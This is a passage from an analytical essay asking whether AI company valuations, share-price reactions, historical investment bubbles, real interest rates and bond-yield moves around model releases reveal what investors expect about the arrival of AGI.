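Looking at the whole industry avoids some of the quirks of a single company. AI companies and their suppliers are building data centres on a scale that only makes sense if customers eventually pay for what the centres produce. The Economist, quoted by Kiplinger, estimates that the planned centres would need roughly $3 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 to earn a conventional return. That is nearly 9% of everything that workers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, earn in a year.

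Other estimates are much lower or much higher. *AI investors face a ‘looming math problem,’ warns top economist* (Pringle, 2026) reports two of the lower ones, one by Mark Zandi of the financial research firm Moody's and one by Robert Bittencourt of the investment firm Apollo. The consulting firm Bain gives the highest estimate, according to Business Standard's *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres*. Emirates 24/7's *The $30 trillion AI question* reports another estimate, by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School.

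| Whose estimate | What the revenue has to pay for | Annual revenue needed | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zandi | The AI sector's costs and investors' returns | $780 billion | 2030 |
| Bittencourt | About 100 gigawatts of computing capacity | $1.5–2 trillion | End of 2028 |
| The Economist | Planned data centres | About $3 trillion | 2030 |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | A 10% return for the US AI sector | $3.55 trillion | 2032 |
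| Bain | Data centres worldwide | $6 trillion | 2031 |

The estimates cover different years and different parts of the industry, which explains some of the spread but probably not all. Bittencourt's is the easiest to follow. He puts the yearly cost of running one gigawatt of capacity, including wear on the equipment, at about $7 billion. The cloud provider, the company that makes the model and the company that sells the finished product each need a profit on top, so he thinks customers must eventually spend $20 billion a year per gigawatt. For a hundred gigawatts, they would have to spend up to $2 trillion a year.

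AI could in principle earn The Economist's $3 trillion without being AGI. Workers in OECD countries earn about $35 trillion a year. If AI made them 20% more productive, the extra output would be worth about $7 trillion. AI companies would need to collect a bit less than half of that, which would be hard. Zandi expects competition between AI companies to keep prices down and businesses to take time to work AI into what they do, so he forecasts only $660 billion in revenue by 2030, $120 billion short of even his own low requirement.

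Bain is less confident that gains of this kind would be enough. It thinks existing AI services might bring in up to $1.8 trillion by 2031, and that the other $4.2 trillion must come from markets that barely exist yet, such as robots and AI-assisted drug discovery. These markets wouldn't necessarily require AGI either, but they would require far more than improvements to office software.

All of these figures are requirements, and a company can build something that never meets them. If data centres need $3 trillion a year to pay for themselves, the people funding them may expect $3 trillion, or they may have miscalculated, or each may expect to be among the winners while the industry as a whole loses money. The spending is evidence of what its backers think AI will be able to do only in the first case.

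### Do valuations imply a 10% chance of AGI?

Commenters on Bouchard's December 2025 forum post argued partly about this. One said market prices were still mostly evidence against Bouchard's view if the question was whether AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving fairly soon. Mathers and Bouchard both replied that more productive office work could explain the prices without AGI. The first commenter then accepted that something less than AGI could justify the investment, but thought the gap between that and full AGI was "pretty small". The commenter added that this belief was peculiar to their own worldview and "not something to bank on".

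The commenter's argument has two steps, and share prices are evidence about only the first, that AI will become valuable enough to justify what investors paid. Suppose investors see a 60% chance of that. Someone who thinks AGI would then follow soon in one case out of five gets a 12% chance of AGI from this route (0.6 × 0.2), while someone who thinks it would follow in one case out of twenty gets 3%. The two people agree about the market and about what investors believe, but they end up on opposite sides of 10% because they disagree about how likely AGI is to follow.

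The size of the gains that investors need matters to the second step. An AI that saves an office worker an hour a week could be very far from AGI, but Damodaran's $1 trillion in revenue comes from a story in which AI replaces highly paid office workers rather than just helping them. JP Morgan has estimated that US productivity would have to grow by 3% to 5% a year for a decade to justify Nvidia's valuation, while the Congressional Budget Office expects 1.75%. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists expected the whole economy to grow by only 3.5% a year even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. Someone who accepts both JP Morgan's estimate and those economists' forecast should think that Nvidia's shareholders are either counting on something close to AGI or paying too much.

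Bouchard's observation that nobody in finance takes AGI seriously is also out of date. In August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI makes better AI, a "key part of the investment thesis", according to Emirates 24/7. It also reports that Anthropic's backers expect AI to be more transformational than the steam engine, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. But Sekhon and Anthropic were selling, and the views of buyers would be more informative. The firm Baillie Gifford put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the offering. Its Peter Singlehurst said he was betting that most of the value would go to "whoever is at the frontier", which a person could believe with or without expecting AGI.

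So Bouchard and Mathers are right that current valuations don't require a 10% chance of AGI soon. But the valuations don't show that investors put the chance below 10% either, since the table of beliefs that fit a $1.5 trillion price included a 50% chance.

### How shares moved on AI news

Changes in a share price may be easier to interpret than its level. Sudden news about AI should move the shares of AI companies if investors think it brings large profits closer. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, provided a rough test of this on Sunday 6 September 2026, when he wrote on X that OpenAI's new Astra model had achieved AGI.

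Nvidia's shares fell 2% when markets reopened on the Tuesday after its CEO, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to AI companies, rose 15%, and those in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%. By Roytburg's count, Huang had announced AGI twice before, and Nvidia fell 0.3% after the previous announcement, in March. Roytburg concludes that investors either don't believe Huang or had already priced AGI in.

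A third possibility is that Huang told investors nothing new. They could try Astra themselves, and his post added only his opinion that it deserved to be called AGI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, explained the day's trading without reference to AGI. He said Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year, so shares in the companies that depend most on OpenAI rose. He described Nvidia as a stock that traders sell when they want money to buy something like CoreWeave. OpenAI also announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem the same Tuesday, which makes it even harder to attribute any of these movements to Huang.

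AI shares fell heavily in November, even though Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month and forecasters such as Patel moved their dates for AGI earlier. The fall is evidence against treating share prices as a measure of AI progress.

Chipmakers' shares had already been falling for months, and the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy index, had peaked on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks close sharply lower on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results* (2026). Huang's resignation in November, over allegations about his private life, unsettled investors further. On 12 November Nvidia fell by as much as 14% during the day and closed 4.3% down, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *US-Marktbericht*. Alphabet, which owns Google and designs its own AI chips, closed 1.8% up, so some investors seem to have been moving money to Nvidia's rivals rather than out of AI.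 By 16 November the Nasdaq was more than 10% below its October peak.

The worst day was 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The Nasdaq fell 5.3%, the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, and Nvidia and CoreWeave each fell more than 10%. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* that Anthropic, whose valuation had reached $2 trillion the day before, fell 9%.

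Journalists and analysts gave many reasons for the falls, and hardly any of them concerned what AI can do:

- Investors doubted that AI companies could earn back the trillions they were spending, and Huang's departure cast doubt on Nvidia's role in financing its own customers.
- Anthropic's offering had absorbed more than $120 billion that might have gone into other shares.
- The US government had tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December, according to The Straits Times.
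- Inflation was higher than expected, and Nebius, another company that rents out computing power, said its revenue would come in at the low end of its forecast, as The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq fall as Nvidia CEO’s exit rattles AI stocks* (2026) had reported on 12 November.

Investors may still have taken the mathematics into account, since shares might have fallen further without the proofs. We can't check this, and the sell-off had so many causes that it is poor evidence for either side. Even if Anthropic's whole value had been a bet on a $30 trillion AGI payoff, a 9% drop in the price would have meant only that investors' estimate of the payoff's probability fell from, say, 5% to about 4.6%.

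### How AGI could push share prices down

AI companies' stock prices can be high without AGI, and they might not be high even if investors see AGI coming. Basil Halperin, an economist who helped run the survey of growth forecasts, told Roytburg that stocks are "a giant pain in the butt" to interpret for this purpose. In an earlier analysis, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish called trying to extract AI timelines from stocks "futile".

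One reason is that competition might keep AGI's makers from earning much, even if AGI is enormously useful. If several companies have it and undercut one another, customers would get most of the benefit. Halperin compares such companies to Uber and Lyft, which earn money but much less than Google or Apple. Nvidia faces an extra risk, because an AI that could do any engineer's job could help rivals design chips as good as Nvidia's.

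Interest rates are another reason. If investors expect AGI to make the economy grow much faster, they will want a higher return before they lend or invest, since they could earn more elsewhere. A company that earns $75 billion a year, with no growth, is worth $1.5 trillion to investors who want 5% a year. If they came to want 10%, they would pay only $750 billion for the same profits. AGI would have to double the company's profits just to keep its share price where it was. This is why Halperin considers real interest rates a cleaner measure of what investors expect.

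Shareholders might also not be allowed to keep the profits. A government could tax the profits heavily, take control of the company or restrict what it sells, and it would have more reason to do so if the company had AGI. Anthropic's shareholders have already accepted some of this risk. WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company may legally weigh their interests against the long-term benefit of humanity and that a trust can choose most of its board, so it could choose strategies that don't make the most money.

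CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who took the risk of extinction seriously would gain nothing by paying less for Anthropic and more for something else, because no investment would pay off if everyone died. Zvi compares Anthropic's shares with its bonds, which would "perform identically" if AI killed everyone. The risk of extinction therefore can't show up as a difference between the prices of investments, but the risk of a smaller disaster, such as a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks, could lower share prices.

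A commenter under the analysis by Chow and colleagues suggested comparing the shares of AI companies with those of other companies. This would partly control for interest rates, which affect both groups, though not equally. It wouldn't show how profits would be divided among AI companies, or separate the value of AGI from the value of very good software. Another comment described a more basic problem. To know how much of Nvidia's value comes from the prospect of AGI, one would need to know what the company would be worth if nobody expected AGI, and there is no market price for that.

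All this makes share prices weaker evidence both for and against AGI being near. Suppose AI shares would be expensive in 75% of the worlds where AGI is near and 60% of the worlds where it isn't. In the other 25% of worlds where AGI is near, competition, interest rates or fear would hold prices down. High prices then have a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and raise a 10% chance that AGI is near to about 12%. Low prices would reduce it to about 6.5%. Someone who thinks AGI would usually be bad for shareholders might replace the 75% with 50%, which would make expensive AI shares slight evidence that AGI is further away.

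## Why investment booms happen and what earlier ones showed

A 60% chance of expensive AI shares in a world where AGI isn't near is plausible, partly because of ordinary AI products. Prices can also rise a long way without good evidence about the technology, even if few investors are foolish and none are copying each other.

### When doubters can't bet

The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that if people disagree about a company and the doubters can't bet against it, the optimists set the price. Suppose 100 people value a start-up's shares at anything from $1 to $100, one person at each dollar figure, and each can afford one share. If the start-up has ten shares, the ten people who value them most buy them at about $91 each. The average valuation is about $50, but the other ninety people can't push the price down by refusing to buy. If forty of them could sell short, each borrowing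 a share and selling it, there would have to be fifty buyers instead of ten, and the price would drop to about $51.

Private companies' shares are almost impossible to short because hardly anyone has any to lend. OpenAI and Anthropic were private in the spring of 2026, so buyers set their valuations, and anyone who thought those valuations absurd had no practical way to push them down.

Tests of Miller's theory have given mixed results. If he is right, shares that analysts disagree about should be overpriced and do badly later. Some earlier research found this, but *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, 2006) used a different measure of disagreement and found that such shares did better than others. These tests used listed shares, most of which investors can short, so they provide little evidence about private companies, where Miller's argument should apply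 most strongly.

Going public doesn't remove the problem at once, because a company may sell only a small part of itself. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* links high prices to a small *float*, the number of shares that people can trade. After many internet companies went public in the 1990s, lock-up agreements stopped insiders from selling for a time. The float grew dramatically as these agreements expired, and internet share prices collapsed over the same period. Anthropic sold only a small fraction of its shares in November 2026, so its price could also fall when insiders begin to sell, even without bad news about AI.

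A share's price can even exceed what the most optimistic investor thinks it is worth. *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2003) models investors who trust their own reading of the news too much, so their opinions keep diverging. Suppose two such investors agree today that a share in an AI company is worth $50, but know they will interpret the upcoming test results for its next model differently. After the results, one will value the share at $60 and the other at $40, and each investor is equally likely to be the one with the higher valuation.

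Whoever owns the share can keep it if he turns out to be the optimist, and otherwise sell it to the other investor for $60. The share is therefore worth $60 to him today, although neither investor thinks the company is worth more than $50. Someone who buys AI shares for this reason only has to expect that somebody else will soon be more excited about AGI, and needs no opinion about when it will arrive.

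### Bets that mostly fail

Venture funds, which invest in young companies, expect most of their investments to fail. A fund might put $10 million into each of twenty start-ups, lose everything on nineteen and get fifty times its money back on the other. It would turn $200 million into $500 million, even though each start-up was likely to fail.

Uncertainty can also make shares more valuable, because shareholders can lose only what they put in. Suppose a company's plan is equally likely to make $1 billion or lose $1 billion of borrowed money. The plan's average profit is zero, but the lenders bear the loss, so the shares are worth $500 million. Doubling the possible gain and loss would also double the value of the shares. News that makes AI's future less predictable could therefore raise share prices without making AGI more likely.

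Goldfarb and Kirsch argue in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) that uncertainty about who will profit is especially effective at raising valuations across a whole industry. In the early 1920s, nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, selling sets or making transmitters, so investors with different theories all found something to buy. AI companies may benefit in the same way. If five companies are competing for a prize worth $5 trillion, and each has backers who give it a 40% chance of winning all of it, each will be valued at $2 trillion. Their combined value will be $10 trillion, twice the prize, even if everyone has judged the technology correctly.

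Booms also attract inexperienced investors. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, investors with less than five years in the business made 10% of venture investments between 1990 and 1994, and 40% by 2000.

### Suppliers who pay their customers

In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Critics compared this with the dot-com boom, when makers of telecoms equipment lent customers the money to buy their products.

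Such *circular financing* complicates the evidence. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, and the AI company reports that it has raised $10 billion, perhaps at a higher valuation than before. Nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet, and an outsider who treats the two reports as separate signs of confidence in AI has counted one decision twice.

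How much confidence that decision shows depends on whether other customers wanted the chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make and nobody else would have bought them, the chipmaker has given up only $3 billion for a stake it values at $10 billion. If other customers would have bought them at full price, it has given up $10 billion in sales for the same stake. Such deals are better evidence of a supplier's confidence when chips are scarce than when it is struggling to sell them.

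### How a crash can be sensible

A boom and a crash don't prove that anyone was foolish. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, describe how prices can rise and fall while investors make no mistakes. Their model works roughly like this:

1. A new technology appears, and nobody knows whether it will raise productivity or lower it. Switching the whole economy to it would be irreversible, so people try it on a small scale first.
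2. The trials go well. Investors expect higher profits, and shares in the companies using the technology rise.
3. It becomes likely that the whole economy will switch. Until now a failure would have hurt only a few small companies, and investors could protect themselves by owning shares in many others. From now on a disappointment would hurt almost every company at once.
4. Investors want a higher return for a risk they can't avoid, so they pay less for the same expected profits. Eventually this outweighs the good news and prices fall.

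For example, a share that earns $5 a year is worth $100 to investors who want a 5% return. If good news doubles the expected earnings to $10, the price rises to $200. If investors then want an 8% return, the price falls to $125, even though they have learned nothing bad about the technology. In this account, share prices fall because the technology is about to take over.

Nobody in the model expects the fall, because most new technologies never reach the third step and investors can't know in advance which ones will. The rise and fall looks like a regular pattern partly because historians study the technologies that succeeded.

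American railways before the Civil War fit the model fairly well. Railway shares fell 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell 34%. Yet the network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to more than 30,000 in 1860. As the model predicts, railway shares also became much more sensitive to movements in the rest of the market in the 1850s, as did Nasdaq shares between 1997 and 2002. This change in risk is the best evidence for the theory, because explanations based on foolish investors don't usually predict it.

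The railway data are thin, and there were also bank failures, an embezzlement scandal and the loss of a large shipment of gold at sea in 1857. The model leaves out heavy investment in the new technology, so it can't explain why companies build too much. Pástor and Veronesi note that billions of dollars' worth of optical fibre from the 1990s was still unused when they wrote, and they accept that irrationality may be part of the explanation. Goldfarb and Kirsch add that theories like Pástor and Veronesi's don't explain why inexperienced investors make bubbles more likely. AI shares fell in November 2026, a month of striking mathematical results, and Pástor and Veronesi's account is one of several that fit the falls equally well.

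### What happened after other run-ups

Mackintosh complained that lists of bubbles include only the ones that popped. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, avoided this by starting with price rises. They looked for every American industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, and in 21 of them prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the next two years, which they counted as a crash. In 31 other countries, they found 107 cases and 53 crashes.

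Crashes were more common after larger rises:

| Minimum rise over two years | US industries that then crashed | Industries abroad that then crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

An American industry had a 14% chance of a crash in an average two-year period, and a sharp rise in prices is a warning that the risk is higher. But people who bought after prices had doubled roughly broke even over the next two years, because gains in some industries offset losses in others. Health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for three more years. Even in the industries that crashed, prices first rose by another 30% on average, which helps explain why doubters often don't sell short during a boom even when they can.

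The 40 cases are not independent, since four belong to the dot-com boom and several others to 1929, and the 80% figure is based on only 15 cases. Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely if prices had become more volatile, companies had issued many new shares, or newer companies had risen faster than older ones. Strong sales growth made no clear difference in the American cases, so AI companies' rapid revenue growth is little reassurance about their share prices.

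These figures measure share prices, and a crash in an industry's shares is a poor guide to whether its products worked. Shares in car, chemical and electrical equipment companies were among those that crashed after 1929, but people kept buying the products.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu and three colleagues, starts from technologies instead of prices. It examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found that 37 had led to bubbles, meaning rapid rises in share prices followed by falls. The innovating companies' shares still beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end, according to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*, so the losers were mostly people who bought late.

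Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. Radio had a large boom and bust, and the telephone and television had smaller ones. Insulin, the laser and polyester had none. Four things made a bubble more likely:

- uncertainty about how companies would make money from the innovation
- *pure plays*, meaning companies whose fortunes depended almost entirely on it and whose shares people could buy
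- an exciting story that gave investors similar expectations
- an influx of inexperienced investors

The last two follow partly from the definition, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if it came with new investors and a story. Their comparison of London and Cleveland is more convincing. In 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with twelve electric lamps. A few wealthy locals funded his company and mostly kept their shares, which hardly anyone else could buy. In London, small investors could easily trade shares in companies using Brush's system, and they had two weeks to pay for them. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and the bubble burst that spring. The lamps worked equally well in both cities, so the boom in London reflected how easily people could speculate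 on the shares.

The crash held back electric lighting. Parliament passed a restrictive law afterward, with encouragement from gas companies, and London remained without electric light well into the 1890s, after Paris and New York had it.

Neither study shows how strongly a boom indicates that a technology will matter. If 37 of 51 important innovations had bubbles, then a technology that is going to matter has about a 73% chance of producing one. A likelihood ratio also requires the rate of bubbles among technologies that disappoint, which lists of major innovations leave out. If that rate were 40%, the ratio would be about 1.8, and if it were also 73%, a boom would not be evidence either way. The bubbles in the 2018 study also came after companies had started selling the innovation. AI companies are selling language models, but investors in those 51 cases were not pricing in a further invention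 as ambitious as AGI.

### Railways, the internet and self-driving cars

The dot-com boom is the best-known case of investors who were right about a technology and still lost their money. In February 2000 the stock market valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the largest traditional toy retailer. In 1999 eToys had taken in $30 million, which Toys "R" Us could take in a single day. The chief executive of eToys was right that shopping was moving online, but the company closed in March 2001 with its shares at nine cents. The Nasdaq index rose from about 1,000 in August 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000, then lost 77% of its value by September 2002. After inflation, it didn't regain its peak until January 2018.

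Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s was several times larger than the dot-com bubble, relative to the economy at the time. DeLong (2025) quotes an argument that such episodes are "productive bubbles", because many of the companies that built the infrastructure went bust, but nobody tore up the tracks, and new companies used them. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, suggests that manias may even be good for society, because companies normally spend too little on research that mostly benefits others. AI investment might leave less behind. About a third of AI capital spending goes on short-lived equipment such as chips, which stay useful for the most advanced work for only about three years, according to analysts cited by the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences.

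Famous booms in which the promised technology never came at all are harder to find, partly because historians of innovation have little reason to study them. Self-driving cars come fairly close. Their promoters said for several years that everyone would soon be travelling in them, and investors put in huge sums. Goldfarb told Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble* that by 2019 the head of Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, doubted that they would ever work in all conditions, because they could not handle bad weather. Robotaxis now carry passengers in some cities, but the cars that investors were promised, which could take anyone anywhere, are years late. If AGI were also years late, the claim that it is *near* would be false.

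It would have been wrong to take the investment in self-driving cars in 2017 as proof that they were about to take over, or to take the Nasdaq's collapse as proof in 2002 that the internet had failed. Shiller (2014) points out that a crash may not even end the boom, since share prices were rising strongly again within a few years of the crashes that began in 1929, 2000 and 2007.

Bouchard asked Mathers how much his forecast would change if an AI bubble popped. This record suggests that it shouldn't change much. About half of all sharp run-ups end in a crash within two years, and many of those crashes were in industries whose products succeeded. Suppose the chance of an AI crash in the next two years is 50% if AGI is near and 60% if it isn't. If the chance that AGI is near starts at 10%, a crash would lower it to about 8.5%, and two years without one would raise it to about 12%.

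## What interest rates say about expected AI

Halperin prefers interest rates to share prices as a guide to expectations about AGI, because he thinks AGI would push interest rates only upwards. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who expect AI to make them very rich have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect AI to kill them. If enough people held either belief, savings would become scarce and borrowers would have to pay higher interest.

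The relevant rate is the long-term *real interest rate*, which is the interest rate minus inflation. Investors can earn it by buying inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices. Suppose such a bond will pay $100, in today's purchasing power, in ten years. If investors pay $74 for it now, they earn a real return, or *yield*, of about 3% a year. If they pay only $50, the yield is about 7%. When people become less keen to save, they pay less for bonds, so yields rise.

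### The formula

Take someone who expects to be 30% richer next year. An extra dollar will be less useful to them then than it is now, perhaps only 77% as useful (1 divided by 1.3). They will lend a dollar today only if they get about $1.30 back. Economists call the general version of this the Ramsey rule. With terms for extinction and uncertainty, it is:

**r ≈ δ + γg + x − ½γ²v**

- **r** is the real interest rate.
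- **δ** is impatience, or how much less people value spending next year just because it is later.
- **γ** measures how fast an extra dollar loses its usefulness as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much from it.
- **g** is the expected yearly growth in what people consume.
- **x** is the yearly risk of human extinction.
- **v** is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

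Chow and colleagues set δ at 1% and γ at 1. If we leave out extinction and uncertainty, ordinary growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%. Real rates in their data never went above 5%. Economists disagree about γ, but even a value of 0.5, near the bottom of the usual range, would give a real rate of 16% with 30% growth.

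The risk of extinction has a similar effect. If there is a 5% chance that nobody will be alive next year, lenders have a 5% chance of never using the repayment, so they want about five percentage points more interest.

Uncertainty pushes interest rates down, because people save to protect themselves against bad outcomes. Suppose AI is equally likely to double your income next year or to halve it by taking your job. On average you will be 25% richer. But if γ is 1, an extra dollar will be half as useful to you in the good case and twice as useful in the bad one, which averages 1.25 times its usefulness today. You would therefore pay up to $1.25 now for a guaranteed dollar next year, which is an interest rate of minus 20%. So AI that makes people richer on average could still lower interest rates if it might also make many of them poorer.

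The rule also assumes that an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents Nicholas Decker's objection that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI invents a $500,000 treatment that adds twenty healthy years to a person's life, people in 2040 may be far richer than today and still have an excellent use for their savings. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, though the link between extinction risk and interest rates would remain.

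### Evidence that growth raises rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, looked for the link in past data and found that high real rates in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States tended to come before ten to twenty years of faster growth. This evidence is weaker than it looks on a graph. The decade after 2005 shares nine years with the decade after 2006, so the data contain few separate cases. Growth and interest rates may also both have drifted down for unrelated reasons.

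The better test uses professional forecasts of growth and inflation from a survey that covers 89 countries. When forecasters raised a country's expected growth over the next ten years by one percentage point, its real interest rate typically rose by about half a point, with estimates ranging from 0.2 points to a full point. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates, so other factors matter more in normal times.

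Chow and colleagues think that 30% growth would outweigh the other influences on real rates. If real rates rose by half a point for each extra point of expected growth, a jump from 2% to 30% would add 14 points, a rise too large to miss. But their main results exclude cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, because those data were noisy, so applying the relationship to a 28-point jump is a long extrapolation.

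They found hardly any direct evidence on extinction risk and interest rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support the claim that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, though people may not respond to an AI forecaster's warning as they would to a doctor's.

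### Two readings of low rates

Long-term real rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote their post. The US 30-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, so buyers accepted a guaranteed loss of purchasing power. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI was then 2040. Chow and colleagues put her forecasts into a standard model, which implied much higher rates than the actual ones.

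Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Investors might be right that transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or they might be badly wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise. They estimated that others could make at least $1 trillion from such a mistake in US government bonds alone.

The *efficient market hypothesis* favours the first explanation. It holds that prices already reflect the available information, so few people can reliably beat the market. Someone who thinks AGI is five years away has to explain why bond investors, with trillions of dollars at stake, have not noticed. Chow and colleagues called the hypothesis a reasonable starting point and described their argument as one of several models people should consider.

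The hypothesis is most convincing for questions that come up often. Investors who misjudge inflation lose money within a year or two, and either learn from the mistake or have less money to invest. No bond investor has lost money by misjudging the date of AGI, so losses have not weeded out those who are bad at predicting it.

AGI might also arrive without the growth that would raise interest rates. An investor who agreed with the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey could be certain that AGI was coming and still expect growth only about a percentage point above normal. By the Ramsey rule with γ at 1, real rates would then rise by only about a point. Low rates are evidence against explosive growth or extinction, and so against AGI only to the extent that AGI would cause either.

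### How far rates would have to rise

Even for AI that does cause explosive growth, the effect on interest rates depends heavily on how likely investors think it is. Suppose the real rate is 3% and will stay there unless transformative AI arrives in exactly ten years, in which case it will jump to 25% for the next twenty years. By the Ramsey rule, 25% would fit growth of 24% a year. An inflation-linked bond pays $100 in 30 years. Its price today, with continuously compounded interest, is:

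- **without AI:** 100 × e^(−0.03 × 30) = $40.66
- **with AI:** 100 × e^(−0.03 × 10 − 0.25 × 20) = $0.50

Investors who don't know which will happen should pay the average of the two prices, weighted by the chance of each:

| Chance of transformative AI in ten years | Price of the bond | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 1% | $40.26 | 3.03% |
| 10% | $36.64 | 3.35% |
| 50% | $20.58 | 5.3% |
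| 100% | $0.50 | 17.7% |

A 10% chance of AI lowers the bond's price by about 10%, because the bond would be almost worthless if AI arrived. Spread over 30 years, that discount raises the yearly return by only about a third of a percentage point. A 10% chance of extinction in ten years would have nearly the same effect, because extinction would also make the bond worthless.

In 2022 the US 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March to 1.6% in December, more than four times the difference between a 0% and a 10% chance in the table. Nobody knows to within a third of a percentage point what the rate would be if investors ignored AI. So bond prices can't settle the argument between someone who gives transformative AI a 10% chance within ten years and someone who gives it none, and the effect of Chappell's 1% would be too small to detect.

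A 50% chance adds more than two percentage points to real rates, which is easier to detect. If most investors were confident that explosive growth or extinction was coming soon, real rates should be well above their usual range, though new goods or a fear of losing out could still hold them down.

### Could anyone profit from correcting the market?

Some critics doubt that interest rates would reflect AGI even if the best-informed investors saw it coming. Investors correct a price when they expect to profit from doing so. But if AGI makes everyone rich or kills everyone, those profits will be worth little to the investors who made them. Well-informed investors could still save less and spend more, but even billionaires can't spend enough to affect interest rates worldwide. Rates would rise only if tens of millions of ordinary savers came to expect AGI.

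The main answer is that the bet can pay off before AGI arrives. Suppose an investor sells the bond in the table short at $40.66, when nobody expects transformative AI. If other investors soon come to see a 10% chance of it, the price falls to $36.64 and the short seller makes about $4. If they come to see a 50% chance, the gain is about $20. The trade works if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. But if they do so only in the last few months before AGI, the short seller may have to pay for years to keep the position open and will have little time to spend the winnings.

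Money could also keep much of its value after AGI. That would make the bet more attractive but weaken the original argument, because people would stop saving only if they expected money to become much less useful to them. Investors therefore have the least reason to bet on the kind of AGI that would raise interest rates most.

The objection is therefore a reason to trust the efficient market hypothesis less for AGI than for, say, inflation. It also suggests that a well-informed minority could be right for some time before rates moved. Interest rates can still be informative, though, because beliefs about AI can spread years before AGI arrives, allowing people who bet on them early to profit.

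### What happened to bond yields when AI models came out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so changes in rates around AI news may be more informative. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) compares yields on US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

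Bond yields fell around model releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. The fall usually began ten to fifteen trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had already seen the models. If the releases made investors think transformative AI was closer, Chow and colleagues' argument predicts that yields should have risen.

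To check whether the new models were disappointing, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast when the first general AI system will be announced. The median forecast date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mostly around the 17 that seemed to be good news for AI progress. This is hard to reconcile with Halperin's comment to Roytburg that the falls suggest "the market on average has been disappointed", unless bond investors had expected much more than the forecasters did.

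With only 30 dates, coincidence is a serious worry. Andrews and Farboodi therefore tried replacing the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times over, to see how often these gave equally extreme results. In another test, they kept the release dates but shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The results are *p-values*, the probability of a change at least this extreme if AI releases had nothing to do with yields. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. These p-values allow for the fact that Andrews and Farboodi tested many bonds at once:

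| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
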